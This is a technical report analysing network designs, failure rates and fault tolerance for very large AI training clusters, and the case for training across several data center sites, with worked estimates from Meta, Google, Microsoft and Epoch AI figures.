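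In Nvidia's own design, the NIC measures congestion on each plane and decides how much to send through it, while the switches choose a path for each packet inside the plane. Switches can react faster than a distant NIC. In Nvidia's simulation of a switch with 256 outgoing ports, queues were small when the switch acted on information 100 nanoseconds old and almost five times as long when the information was one microsecond old. The drawback is that NICs and switches must work together, whereas MRC needs little from the switches. Nvidia, which also helped develop MRC, reports that its own design reached 98 percent of the maximum rate on test networks of about 1,000 GPUs.

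Neither approach removes every shared component. OpenAI's four-plane NICs send all four links through one optical transceiver. If that transceiver fails, the GPU loses all four planes, and MRC cannot route around the failure.

Meta has also adopted a multi-plane network, the Flattened Planar Fabric, which Sunkad and Baldonado presented in October 2026. It is meant to support larger clusters with lower latency and relies on MetaRoCE, Meta's own spraying protocol. @Scale's *Networking 2026* (2026) describes MetaRoCE as treating Ethernet as inherently prone to losing packets and handling the losses in the NIC. Meta (2026) tested MetaRoCE on four and eight planes with up to 4,000 simultaneous connections and found that throughput rose in proportion to the number of planes. MetaRoCE kept about 86 percent of its throughput when 1 percent of packets were lost. MRC kept about a third at the same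 loss rate, but the two tests used different set-ups, so the figures don't show which protocol is better.

Newer switches will not necessarily let two tiers connect more GPUs. Converge Digest's *Edgecore Debuts First 102.4 Tbps Open Switches for AI Fabrics* describes a single-chip switch with up to 512 logical ports, the same number as each switch in the eight-plane example. Two tiers can therefore still connect at most 131,072 GPUs, and the extra capacity either halves the number of planes or doubles the bandwidth per GPU.

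### Scheduled fabrics

MRC puts the work of spraying and handling disorder in the NIC. A scheduled fabric puts it in the switches. Meta (2025) describes how its version, the Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric, moves a packet:

1. The packet enters a lower switch, which places it in a queue reserved for its destination port.
2. The lower switch requests permission to send from the switch at the destination, which grants credits according to the capacity available.
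3. The first switch cuts the packet into small cells and sprays them over all the links.
4. The destination switch reassembles the packet and delivers it in order.

Data enters the fabric only when the far end has room for it, so large transfers should not pile up on particular links. To the NICs, the fabric behaves like an ordinary network with in-order delivery, so an operator can mix GPUs and NICs from different makers. Meta (2025) gives another reason in its August slides for keeping reordering out of the NIC: as GPUs spread over longer distances, more packets are in flight at once and can arrive out of order.

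Meta builds a zone from two identical planes and joins four zones through a second stage of spine switches. Meta (2025) reported in October that this two-stage design connects 18,432 GPUs. All of them can send at full speed, and the longest path crosses five switches. To connect more GPUs, Meta joins five of these four-zone groups through an ordinary routed network with an oversubscription of 4.5:1. The total is 92,160 GPUs, but each gets only about 178 Gb/s if all of them send outside their group at once. Meta expects little traffic between groups because of how it divides its models, but some of the collisions that the scheduled fabric prevents can occur there.

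AMD recommends a limit of roughly 32,000 GPUs for a three-tier network that uses scheduling throughout, citing technical limitations. Scheduled switches also use more power than ordinary ones. For a cluster of about 2,000 GPUs, AMD estimates that they draw 156 kW under load, compared with 69 kW for ordinary switches. Both figures are small next to the 3.6 MW that the servers draw, but the difference is about 43 watts per GPU. Araujo and colleagues also object that commercial fabrics that spread traffic in the switches and deliver it in order are proprietary and need the same kind of equipment throughout.

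### Torus and optically switched networks

A torus links each chip directly to its neighbors in a grid, with no packet switches between them. Links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side. In a three-dimensional torus, each chip has six neighbors, and its router forwards data meant for chips farther away.

Google's TPU v4 system groups chips into 4×4×4 cubes of 64, then joins the cubes through optical circuit switches, which direct light from one fiber to another without reading packets. The switches are slow to reconfigure, but that hardly matters if the operator sets them once at the start of a job. Between jobs, the operator can reconfigure them to change the network's shape and leave out broken machines.

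Each cube uses two ports on every optical switch, one for each of two opposite faces. A switch with R ports can therefore serve R/2 cubes. With *m* chips along each side of a cube, Feng and colleagues give the maximum size as:

chips = (R/2) × *m*³

With 128-port switches and *m* = 4, the limit is 64 × 64 = 4,096 chips. Arranging them as a three-dimensional torus with 16 chips on each side puts the farthest pair 24 hops apart, eight in each dimension.

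Ring exchanges suit a torus because every transfer goes to a neighbor. Expert traffic suits it poorly because it runs between many distant pairs of chips, which have to share the links between the torus's halves. A torus with eight chips per side has 512 chips and 128 of these links. Doubling the side to 16 multiplies the chips by eight but the links by only four, to 512. Google can twist the wrap-around links to improve this, but by less than a factor of two.

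RailX, the design that Feng and colleagues propose, would reach much larger sizes by using more optical switches. It places *m* × *m* chips in each node and arranges the nodes in a square grid with R/2 on each side. Every row and every column of nodes has its own group of optical switches, so no single switching layer has to reach them all:

chips = (R/2)² × *m*²

With R = 128 and *m* = 5, this gives 102,400 chips. Switches with 320 ports and nodes of four chips give the same total.

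The formula gives the size of the physical system, and what it can do depends on how the operator connects the optical switches. To join all 102,400 chips as a torus, the longest path takes 128 optical hops, plus others inside the nodes. A layout known as HyperX links every node directly to all the others in its row and column, so the longest path takes only two optical hops. Its size depends on *r*, the number of rails per dimension, which is *m* times the number of optical ports on each chip edge:

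chips = (*r* + 1)² × *m*²

With four optical ports per chip edge and *m* = 5, *r* is 20 and the network joins 11,025 chips. An intermediate layout, Dragonfly, would join 33,600 chips with three optical hops. HyperX would need about 13 ports per edge to reach 102,400 chips.

By Feng and colleagues' formulas, the torus with R-port switches offers 8/R times as much all-to-all bandwidth per chip as HyperX, or one-sixteenth as much with 128 ports. They estimate that RailX would cost less than 10 percent as much as a fat-tree with the same all-reduce bandwidth, but up to half as much as one with the same all-to-all bandwidth, so it would save less for mixture-of-experts models. RailX is only a proposal, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia's customers already run multi-plane networks in production.

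### Comparing the designs

The rail and plane sizes below assume 51.2 Tb/s switches, full bandwidth within each rail or plane, and servers of eight GPUs. The torus and RailX entries count hops between chips or nodes, and such a hop is not equivalent to a packet switch.

| Design | Maximum size | Longest path | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail-optimized, two tiers | 2,048 GPUs | 3 switches | A failed lower switch affects many servers |
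| Rail-only, one tier | 512 GPUs | 1 switch and a transfer inside a server | Expert traffic loads the links inside servers |
| Separate rails, two tiers each | 16,384 GPUs | 3 switches and a transfer inside a server | Expert traffic loads the links inside servers |
| Eight planes, two tiers | 131,072 GPUs | 3 switches | Needs packet spraying and complex cabling |
| Scheduled fabric | 18,432 GPUs in Meta's two-stage design; AMD recommends no more than about 32,000 | 5 switches in Meta's design | Specialized switches that use more power |
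| TPU v4 torus with optical switches | 4,096 chips | 24 hops between chips | Little bandwidth for expert traffic |
| RailX as a torus (proposed) | 102,400 chips | 128 optical hops, plus hops inside nodes | Very little bandwidth for expert traffic |
| RailX as HyperX (proposed), four ports per chip edge | 11,025 chips | 2 optical hops, plus hops inside nodes | Size depends on the number of optical ports per chip |

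## Judging whether one training job can use the whole cluster

The sizes in the last section count the GPUs that a network can connect, but one training job may not be able to keep them all busy. In synchronous training, every replica waits for the slowest exchange, and one broken GPU can stop the whole job. Both problems get worse as the job grows, even on a network with full bandwidth.

### Delay from distance and from numbers

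Every switch on a route delays a message, and so does the cable. Araujo and colleagues measured a delay of 1.45 microseconds for two switches. At that rate, seven switches add about 5 microseconds, which is about how long light takes to travel through a kilometer of optical fiber.

Power limits often force Meta to spread its GPUs over long distances, according to Bland in *AI Infra at Meta*. Compared with latency within a rack, Meta's latency is 7 times as high between racks, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings. Si and colleagues attribute these increases mainly to accumulated switching delays and longer cables.

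These are ratios, so the table below assumes a same-rack latency of 5 microseconds for illustration, which gives 35 microseconds between racks and 150 between buildings. The table shows only the latency part of an all-reduce, not the time to move the data, and assumes every round covers the stated distance.

| GPUs taking part | Ring, between racks | Ring, between buildings | Tree, between buildings |
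|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 ms | 4.5 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 128 | 9 ms | 38 ms | 2.1 ms |
| 1,024 | 72 ms | 307 ms | 3.0 ms |
| 16,384 | 1,147 ms | 4,915 ms | 4.2 ms |

The ring figures are upper bounds, because a well-ordered ring crosses between buildings only a few times. They still show why, for exchanges with many participants, Meta uses algorithms in which the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of participants. Meta keeps the ring for gradient exchanges between replicas because each exchange has at most about 16 participants, one from each replica. With 500 MB of gradients and links of 50 GB/s, moving the data takes about 19 milliseconds, and the delay adds at most 4.5 milliseconds. A ring also puts less simultaneous traffic on the oversubscribed links between buildings.

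Long delays can also leave a link partly empty. A 50 GB/s link with a 150-microsecond delay can hold 7.5 MB of data in transit. NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library, sent pipeline traffic in pieces of 128 to 512 KB, which Si and colleagues found too small to hide the delay. Meta's replacement allows more unacknowledged data on a connection between buildings than on one within a rack.

### How often a large job stops

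If each GPU fails once in 80,000 hours on average (about nine years), a group of 16,384 has a GPU failure about every five hours. Other server parts also break. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 had a failure about every three hours, according to *FFTrainer* (2025), and recovery could take tens of minutes.

If failures are independent, the average time between them is:

days between failures = 1 ÷ (servers × failures per server per day)

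*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) checked this formula against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per day for every 1,000 eight-GPU servers. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours, and one on 131,072 every 14 minutes.

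Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes at that scale. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent.

Several parts of the restart take longer on a larger cluster or are hard to shorten:

- Finding replacement GPUs can take five minutes, though keeping spares ready removes most of that.
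- Setting up connections between the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's modified software.
- The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

The 44 percent figure doesn't include the work a job has to repeat after a full restart. The job resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and other training records, so it loses any work done since. With a checkpoint every four minutes, each failure would destroy two minutes of work on average, and useful time would fall to about 33 percent.

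The result also depends heavily on the failure rate. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 98,304 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes on average. But Salpekar and colleagues report a rate of only 2.3 for a Meta job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs and spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. At that rate, the larger job would fail every 51 minutes, and full restarts would leave 80 percent of its time useful. On the larger cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year. At 17.5, a job on 98,304 GPUs would fail every 6.7 minutes, which is less time than a 10-minute restart takes.

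A better network would prevent only some of these stops. In the 32,000-GPU job, switches and cables caused 5.3 percent of unexpected interruptions, while faults in GPU memory caused 22.9 percent.

### Restarting one replica

Salpekar and colleagues' system, Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), restarts only the replica that contains the broken GPU. Each replica occupies thousands of GPUs in one building, so only gradients travel between buildings. After a failure:

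1. The healthy replicas stop receiving data from the failed one. After 60 seconds, the software treats this as a failure.
2. Each healthy replica checks whether all its GPUs had finished exchanging gradients. If they had, it updates its weights. Otherwise it repeats the step without the failed replica.
3. Training continues on the healthy replicas while the failed one gets new hardware and restarts.
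4. The restarted replica copies the current weights from healthy replicas while they compute the next step. It then contributes gradients of zero to the all-reduce, which leave the sum unchanged. It receives the same sum as the others and makes the same update, so its weights now match theirs.

NCCL cannot easily add or remove participants during a job, so Meta wrote its own all-reduce, in which CPUs manage the connections and GPUs move the data. This version's speed was close to NCCL's.

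Meta tested the system once at full scale, on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The GPUs formed 12 replicas of 8,192, each training a model with several trillion parameters. When the researchers shut down one replica, all training stopped for about three minutes. The other 11 then continued at their normal speed of about 450 trillion operations per second per GPU. When the replica rejoined, it delayed the others by about another 100 seconds.

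The measured stops therefore add up to more than four and a half minutes. Salpekar and colleagues use a total of three minutes, leaving out 90 seconds of the first stop that they traced to a software bug and a system that smooths changes in power use. They had fixed the bug and found a solution for the other delay, but had not repeated the test at full scale.

Their calculation of useful time covers one 18-minute cycle:

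- For 8 minutes, all 12 replicas train.
- For 7 minutes, 11 of the 12 train, which is equivalent to 6.4 minutes of full training.
- For 3 minutes, none do.

The total is 14.4 minutes, or 80 percent. (The published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68 percent.) With the measured stops, the figure would be about 72 percent. Both 80 and 72 percent are far better than 44 percent, but they depend on an estimated failure rate, because nobody ran the job long enough to measure it at this scale.

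Removing replicas also changes how much text each update uses, which might harm the model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs, with models that use three billion parameters per token, trained on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, two failures each removed three replicas for 4,000 steps. The training error fluctuated for a while, but the final error and the scores on four evaluation sets were indistinguishable from those of an uninterrupted run. Reducing the size of updates while replicas were missing smoothed the fluctuations. At full scale, failures would be much shorter but would come about every 54 steps, so the claim that they do no lasting harm at that scale is an extrapolation.

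Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the computing power lost per failure, but every replica needs enough memory for the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas. Other researchers have proposed giving replicas overlapping work so that the others can cover for a failed one. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a method with up to 600,000 GPUs and found that it cut training time by 40 to 50 percent compared with traditional replication. There is little basis for choosing between such methods. *FailBench* (Aljbab, 2026) found no published study comparing them on the same cluster under the same faults, and proposed a test system to do so.

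### Delays from network faults

Some faults slow a job without stopping it. Araujo and colleagues describe several in production jobs that used MRC, the packet-spraying protocol.

A job on 75,000 GPUs started without a list of broken links, so its NICs sent some packets down broken paths. Each connection lost fewer than five packets in the first minute, and within a couple of minutes losses fell well below one packet in 25 million. The effect on training time was small because large jobs have to start slowly anyway to avoid disturbing the power grid.

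During a 75,000-GPU job, operators had to reboot upper-tier switches four times. In one case, the switch stopped forwarding packets although it still appeared to be running. About a quarter of connections lost packets, roughly 580,000 in all. Throughput dipped briefly, then recovered as the NICs moved traffic to other paths. The reboot itself had no visible effect.

In a 50,000-GPU job, a faulty transceiver on a lower-tier switch repeatedly dropped its links to four servers, three of which were working on the job. Throughput for the whole job fell by about 25 percent for a minute and then recovered. The job did not crash, and the operators did not have to remove the servers.

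Links between the two tiers constantly failed briefly, but this had so little effect that repairing them became a low priority. Links between a NIC and its switch matter more because each GPU has only a few such links.

These results show that a very large synchronous job can survive many network faults. They do not include the share of time that the jobs spent training. MRC also does not help when a GPU breaks.

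### A 2024 estimate of the upper limit

Even a cluster that never failed would reach a point where moving data took longer than computing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that point in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). A direct test would need millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model and searched for the best way to divide a three-month training run across them.

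Researchers have found two limits. One is that dividing a model among more GPUs leaves each GPU with less arithmetic to do per byte it moves. For H100s training a dense model (one not divided into experts), utilization began to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. At the chip speed used earlier for Llama 3.1, a run that size would need roughly six million H100s.

The other limit comes from steps that GPUs cannot do at the same time, and more hardware does not move it:

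1. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in sequence on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. With 100 layers and at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months then allow at most 2.2 billion steps. At four million tokens per step, that is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
3. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model would have about 440 trillion parameters.
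4. At six operations per parameter per token, training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Since the result depends on the square of several inputs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered it accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100. Doubling the batch or the length of the run would quadruple the limit. The unknown that affects the result most is how fast the batch can grow with the model. Under an assumption they thought rather optimistic, utilization falls at 3 × 10³³ instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

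Several of their assumptions no longer match large clusters:

| Assumption in 2024 | Later systems | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs per scale-up network | 72 in Nvidia's GB200 systems | Raises it; with every GPU on one such network, the model gave 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 400 Gb/s per GPU between servers | 800 Gb/s in recent clusters | Raises it, but faster chips offset some of the gain |
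| One expert per token | Eight in DeepSeek-V3 | Lowers it, because more data has to move |
| Equal bandwidth between all servers | Oversubscription of 1:2.8 between Meta's zones and buildings | Lowers it if demanding traffic crosses those links |
| No failures | A projected failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs | Lowers it |

The last row matters most because, even at the lower failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, six million GPUs would have a failure about every 48 seconds. A job that restarted completely after each failure would make no progress, so failures would stop it long before data movement did. The estimate also assumes an exchange at every step, which low-communication training avoids.

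### Checks to make

**Useful training time.** Kokolis and colleagues define this as productive time divided by all the time a job was running or waiting to run. Restarting, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work do not count as productive. For a long job that rarely waits for GPUs, they estimate it as:

useful share ≈ [1 − (restart time + ½ × checkpoint interval) ÷ time between failures] ÷ [1 + time to save a checkpoint ÷ checkpoint interval]

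A job on 16,384 GPUs that fails every 108 minutes, takes 10 minutes to restart, and pauses for 30 seconds every 10 minutes to save a checkpoint does useful work 82 percent of the time. The formula works only if the time lost to each failure is much shorter than the time between failures, so it does not apply to full restarts at 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

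**Utilization** is the arithmetic a GPU completes for the model, as a percentage of its theoretical maximum. It can be low even when a job runs without interruption. Meta's 450 trillion operations per second per GPU is about 45 percent of an H100's maximum for 16-bit numbers but only 23 percent of its maximum for 8-bit numbers, so a utilization figure means little without the number format. Developers usually measure utilization while the job is running normally, which leaves out stops. Multiplying it by useful time accounts for them. For example, 45 percent utilization and 80 percent useful time give 36 percent of the theoretical maximum.

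Recovery time should cover the whole period from the fault until the job returns to its normal speed, including any delay when repaired GPUs rejoin. The best evidence comes from deliberately causing a failure during a full-size job. A test on a small part of the cluster will understate recovery time, because setting up connections takes longer with more GPUs.

The relevant number is how many GPUs contributed to the same model updates. The larger cluster in Kokolis and colleagues' study had 16,000 GPUs and was 83 percent busy on average, but its largest jobs used only about 4,000. Claims about capability also need evidence from a specific job. Jose's *From Transport to Collectives* (2026) describes synchronous training on more than 100,000 GPUs, while the largest production job that Araujo and colleagues document used 75,000.

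The benefit of a larger cluster depends on both job size and useful time. With full restarts and 44 percent useful time, 98,304 GPUs do as much work as about 43,700 GPUs that never stop. A job on 32,768 GPUs with 96 percent useful time does the work of about 31,500. Tripling the number of GPUs would therefore increase useful work by only about 40 percent. If the larger job reached 80 percent useful time, the increase would be about 150 percent.

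## Deciding whether to spread training over several sites

A single campus may not have enough power for all the GPUs a training job needs, or may not get it in time. The developer can instead build at several sites and connect them, but this adds the cost of the links and can slow every exchange of gradients.

### What a second site offers and costs

The main reason to spread training over several sites is usually power. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, quotes the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, as saying that some locations could readily support one gigawatt (GW) but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. The largest sites take less time to build, going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.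 Some developers fill the gap with their own generators, but when Epoch AI wrote its study of decentralized training, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

Utilities have a financial reason to prefer several smaller customers. If an AI company goes bankrupt or needs less power than it ordered, the utility has paid for equipment that nobody uses. It can find a new customer for 300 MW more easily than for 5 GW. Smaller loads also put less strain on any one part of the grid.

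Land and cooling also affect this decision. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. At its Fairwater data centers, Microsoft stacks racks on two floors to shorten the cables, but each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, and the cooling system has to remove the heat from one place. Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that these limits are driving clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers. However, 100,000 chips is not a firm threshold, since Microsoft describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs at each Fairwater site.

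Epoch AI also lists several drawbacks. Long links can fail, and checkpointing, scheduling and synchronization become harder. The developer needs permits and skilled workers in several places, and permission to lay fiber across state lines. Another risk is that better training methods will require more communication. A single campus can run any method that works across several sites, and may be able to run some that don't.

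Adding a second site shortens a training run unless it makes each step much slower. Suppose a run would take 200 days on one campus. A second campus of equal size would cut that to 100 days if exchanges between the two took no time, or 105 days if they made every step 5 percent longer. Steps would have to take twice as long to cancel the saving. However, the developer could use the second campus for other work, so it should also consider the computing time that work would lose.

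### Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW run

Epoch AI studied the extreme case of a training run that draws 10 GW, more than the largest US power plant can produce. It picked 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A data center near each plant would hold some of the GPUs, and 4,800 km of fiber would join the sites in a ring.

They assumed that the whole run was pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In practice, much of the computing power would probably go to work that is easier to spread out. The calculation has five steps:

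1. Ten gigawatts would support about 51,000 racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30 percent of their peak speed, they would complete about 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, 100 times as many as the largest run at the time.
2. That is enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, on 2,000 trillion tokens.
3. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run needs 1.8 million steps, so each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
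4. Each site trains on its own share of the batch. The sites then run an all-reduce that sends data around the ring in both directions at once. At two bytes per gradient, each link carries about 144 terabytes in each direction.
5. A link of 6,000 Tb/s moves that data in about 190 milliseconds. Signals take another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fiber, so the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5 percent of the step.

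If the GPUs did no computing during the exchange, the run would take almost five days longer. Overlapping the two would shorten the delay.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, of which $290 million is for fiber, mostly for burying it, and $120 million is for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, not counting another $150 billion for GPU racks.

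The estimate leaves out the optical transceivers. At 800 Gb/s per channel, each link needs 7,500 transceivers at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, over eight times as much as the rest of the network. Even with the transceivers included, the network would cost less than 2 percent as much as the buildings and racks combined.

The training time lost to limited bandwidth is worth more than the links between sites. Slowing $240 billion of equipment by 5 percent is like leaving $12 billion of it unused for the whole run, so a developer may do better to buy more than the minimum bandwidth.

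The table shows how much the result depends on three of the assumptions. The first row follows Epoch AI's design, and each of the other rows changes one input. All four rows assume no overlap.

| Design | Exchange per step | Added to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 0.22 seconds | 4.6 days |
| Ring twice as long | 0.24 seconds | 5.1 days |
| Links of 200 Tb/s, the capacity of the transatlantic MAREA cable | 5.8 seconds | 122 days |
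| Batches of 63 million tokens | 0.22 seconds | 80 days |

Bandwidth and batch size matter far more than distance, which can double with little effect. Batch size is the less certain of the two, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from research suggesting that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3, by comparison, used at most 63 million tokens per batch. If a 72-trillion-parameter model could not learn efficiently from much larger batches, its developer would need faster links, more overlap between computation and communication, or less frequent exchanges.

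The design uses almost all of the 10.03 GW of spare capacity on Epoch AI's list, and Epoch AI considers it unlikely that these particular plants could provide that much. The largest, in Maryland, generates only 2 percent of the electricity it could produce in a year because it runs mainly when demand peaks. A data center there might have to use less power at those times. The other sites would then have to wait for it unless the developer gave it a smaller share of the batch.

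Epoch AI also treats coordination within each site as a solved problem. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure about every 80 seconds, or once every 17 training steps. A single campus of the same size would have that problem too. The study therefore makes a good case that distance would not prevent a 10 GW run, but it does not show that anyone could keep such a run going.

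### The case for one large campus

Epoch AI concludes that companies will prefer large single campuses and will spread a run over several sites only when they have no other option. The growth of single campuses since then supports this view. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by IT power, which is the power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. In November 2026, the three largest were:

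- New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 MW.
- SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with about 946 MW.
- OpenAI's site at Abilene, with about 824 MW.

The 23-site design would have about 7,400 MW of IT power, roughly seven times as much as the largest current campus. Microsoft plans to expand its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to about 2,263 MW in 2028, and Crusoe says its planned campus in Wyoming could grow to 10,000 MW.

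Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that synchronous training at a single site was reaching a breaking point. The largest clusters then had about 100,000 GPUs, but single sites have kept growing. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would supply the same computing power. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026.

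One campus can already support a very large training run. In December 2025, Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Epoch AI now estimates that the site has 769,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as many as at the time of Lee's estimate. Running at 30 percent of peak speed for 100 days, the site could complete about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times as many as were used in the largest run Epoch AI knew of when it wrote its 10 GW study.

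Better chips will also reduce the power needed for a given run. Based on Epoch AI's projection for mid-2028, the Wisconsin site alone could complete 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, nearly half as many as the 23-site design.

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Operators can also divide a campus among many jobs.

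The number of GPUs one job can use may therefore be a tighter limit than the number a campus can hold. Even Araujo and colleagues' 75,000-GPU job would fill only part of a Fairwater site. A developer has little reason to extend a pretraining job to a second site until the job could use more GPUs than the first site can power in time.

### What developers have documented

Announcements about multi-site training often merge four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

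- **The sites are linked.** A description of the network is enough to support this.
- **The sites share other work.** For example, one site generates answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, while another updates the weights. Evidence would show which jobs ran where.
- **One pretraining run spanned the sites.** This needs an account of a particular model whose replicas at different sites contributed to the same weights.
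- **The run was efficient.** This needs a comparison with the speed that the same GPUs reach without the long links.

Google has the best-documented record of training across sites. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPUs in several data centers. The TPUs were grouped into superpods of 4,096. Google split the model across the TPUs in each superpod and used synchronous data parallelism between superpods. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the pretraining run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but he did not disclose the number of sites.

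Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a similar way, using several groups of 8,960 newer TPUs in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the run used two to 20 of these groups in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly on one campus. Patel and colleagues describe Google campuses that are farther apart, with three around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles away. Neither Gemini run is evidence of training across distant regions.

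**GPT-4.5.** OpenAI has said less. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a recorded discussion at OpenAI, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the computing power they needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI turned to "multicluster training". This suggests that one run used several clusters, but they could have been in one building or in different states. Tootoonchian also said that the run was at the edge of what OpenAI's system could handle and that the next tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance.

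Microsoft has made the boldest claims about distance. In November 2025, it announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. A dedicated fiber-optic wide-area network connects them to each other and to older Microsoft supercomputers. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But in the same article, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

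The Wisconsin site was probably not ready for such a job at the time. Epoch AI lists it as having no working AI computing power in late January 2026 and about 450,000 H100-equivalents in mid-April. The announcement therefore shows that Microsoft had built a link and intended to train across it, but not that the two sites had trained a model together.

The second claim, that the sites share other work, is plausible for Fairwater. Microsoft designed the network to move jobs such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation between sites. Much of this work tolerates delay better than synchronous pretraining does. Microsoft has not given figures for how much of it the sites share.

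OpenAI has since said that it trains frontier models in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, but that does not mean a single run used both sites, and as of early December 2026 neither company appears to have published an account of such a run. Distance alone would not rule it out, because a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles of fiber, which is short compared with a training step of several seconds.

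Epoch AI estimates that the two sites together have about 1,005 MW of IT power, slightly less than New Carlisle alone. Linking them has not yet given Microsoft more power than the largest single campus has, although it may in the future.

| Project | Sites linked? | Sites share other work? | One pretraining run spanned sites? | Efficiency between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Yes | Not reported | Yes, at an undisclosed number of sites | Not published |
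| Gemini 2.5 | Data centers linked; distance unknown | Not reported | Several data centers, perhaps on one campus | Not published |
| GPT-4.5 | Clusters linked; locations unknown | Not reported | Several clusters, perhaps at one site | Not published |
| Fairwater | Yes | Designed to; amount not reported | Planned; no completed run reported | Not published |

Newer announcements mostly describe what a network could do. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect 134,000 of its latest training TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites. At 134,000 chips per data center, a million-chip cluster would need at least eight data centers. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google promises "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, meaning that speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips. Neither page reports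 a training run of that size.

Smaller runs provide firmer evidence that training across regions is possible. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model across four US regions over low-bandwidth networks, and Epoch AI mentions an Nvidia test with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart.

### Measuring efficiency between sites

Google's figures for *goodput*, its term for useful training time, measure a different kind of efficiency. Gemini Ultra's goodput, which excludes repeated steps, was 97 percent, up from 85 percent for earlier models. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) give 93 percent for Gemini 2.5 in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* and call the Gemini Ultra figure a similar measure.

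The two figures are not quite comparable. The TPUs spent 93.4 percent of the Gemini 2.5 run computing, but about 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats or had to be undone. If those steps took as long as the others, about 89 percent of the time went to useful new steps.

The figures show that Google lost little time to failures, but neither measures the cost of distance. When part of the system failed during the Gemini 2.5 run, the rest usually resumed within tens of seconds and continued at about 97 percent of full speed. Jouppi and colleagues define goodput relative to a system's speed in normal operation. If long links made every step 20 percent longer, normal operation would be slower, and goodput could still be 97 percent.

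A developer can measure the cost of distance by comparing the sites' combined speed with their separate speeds:

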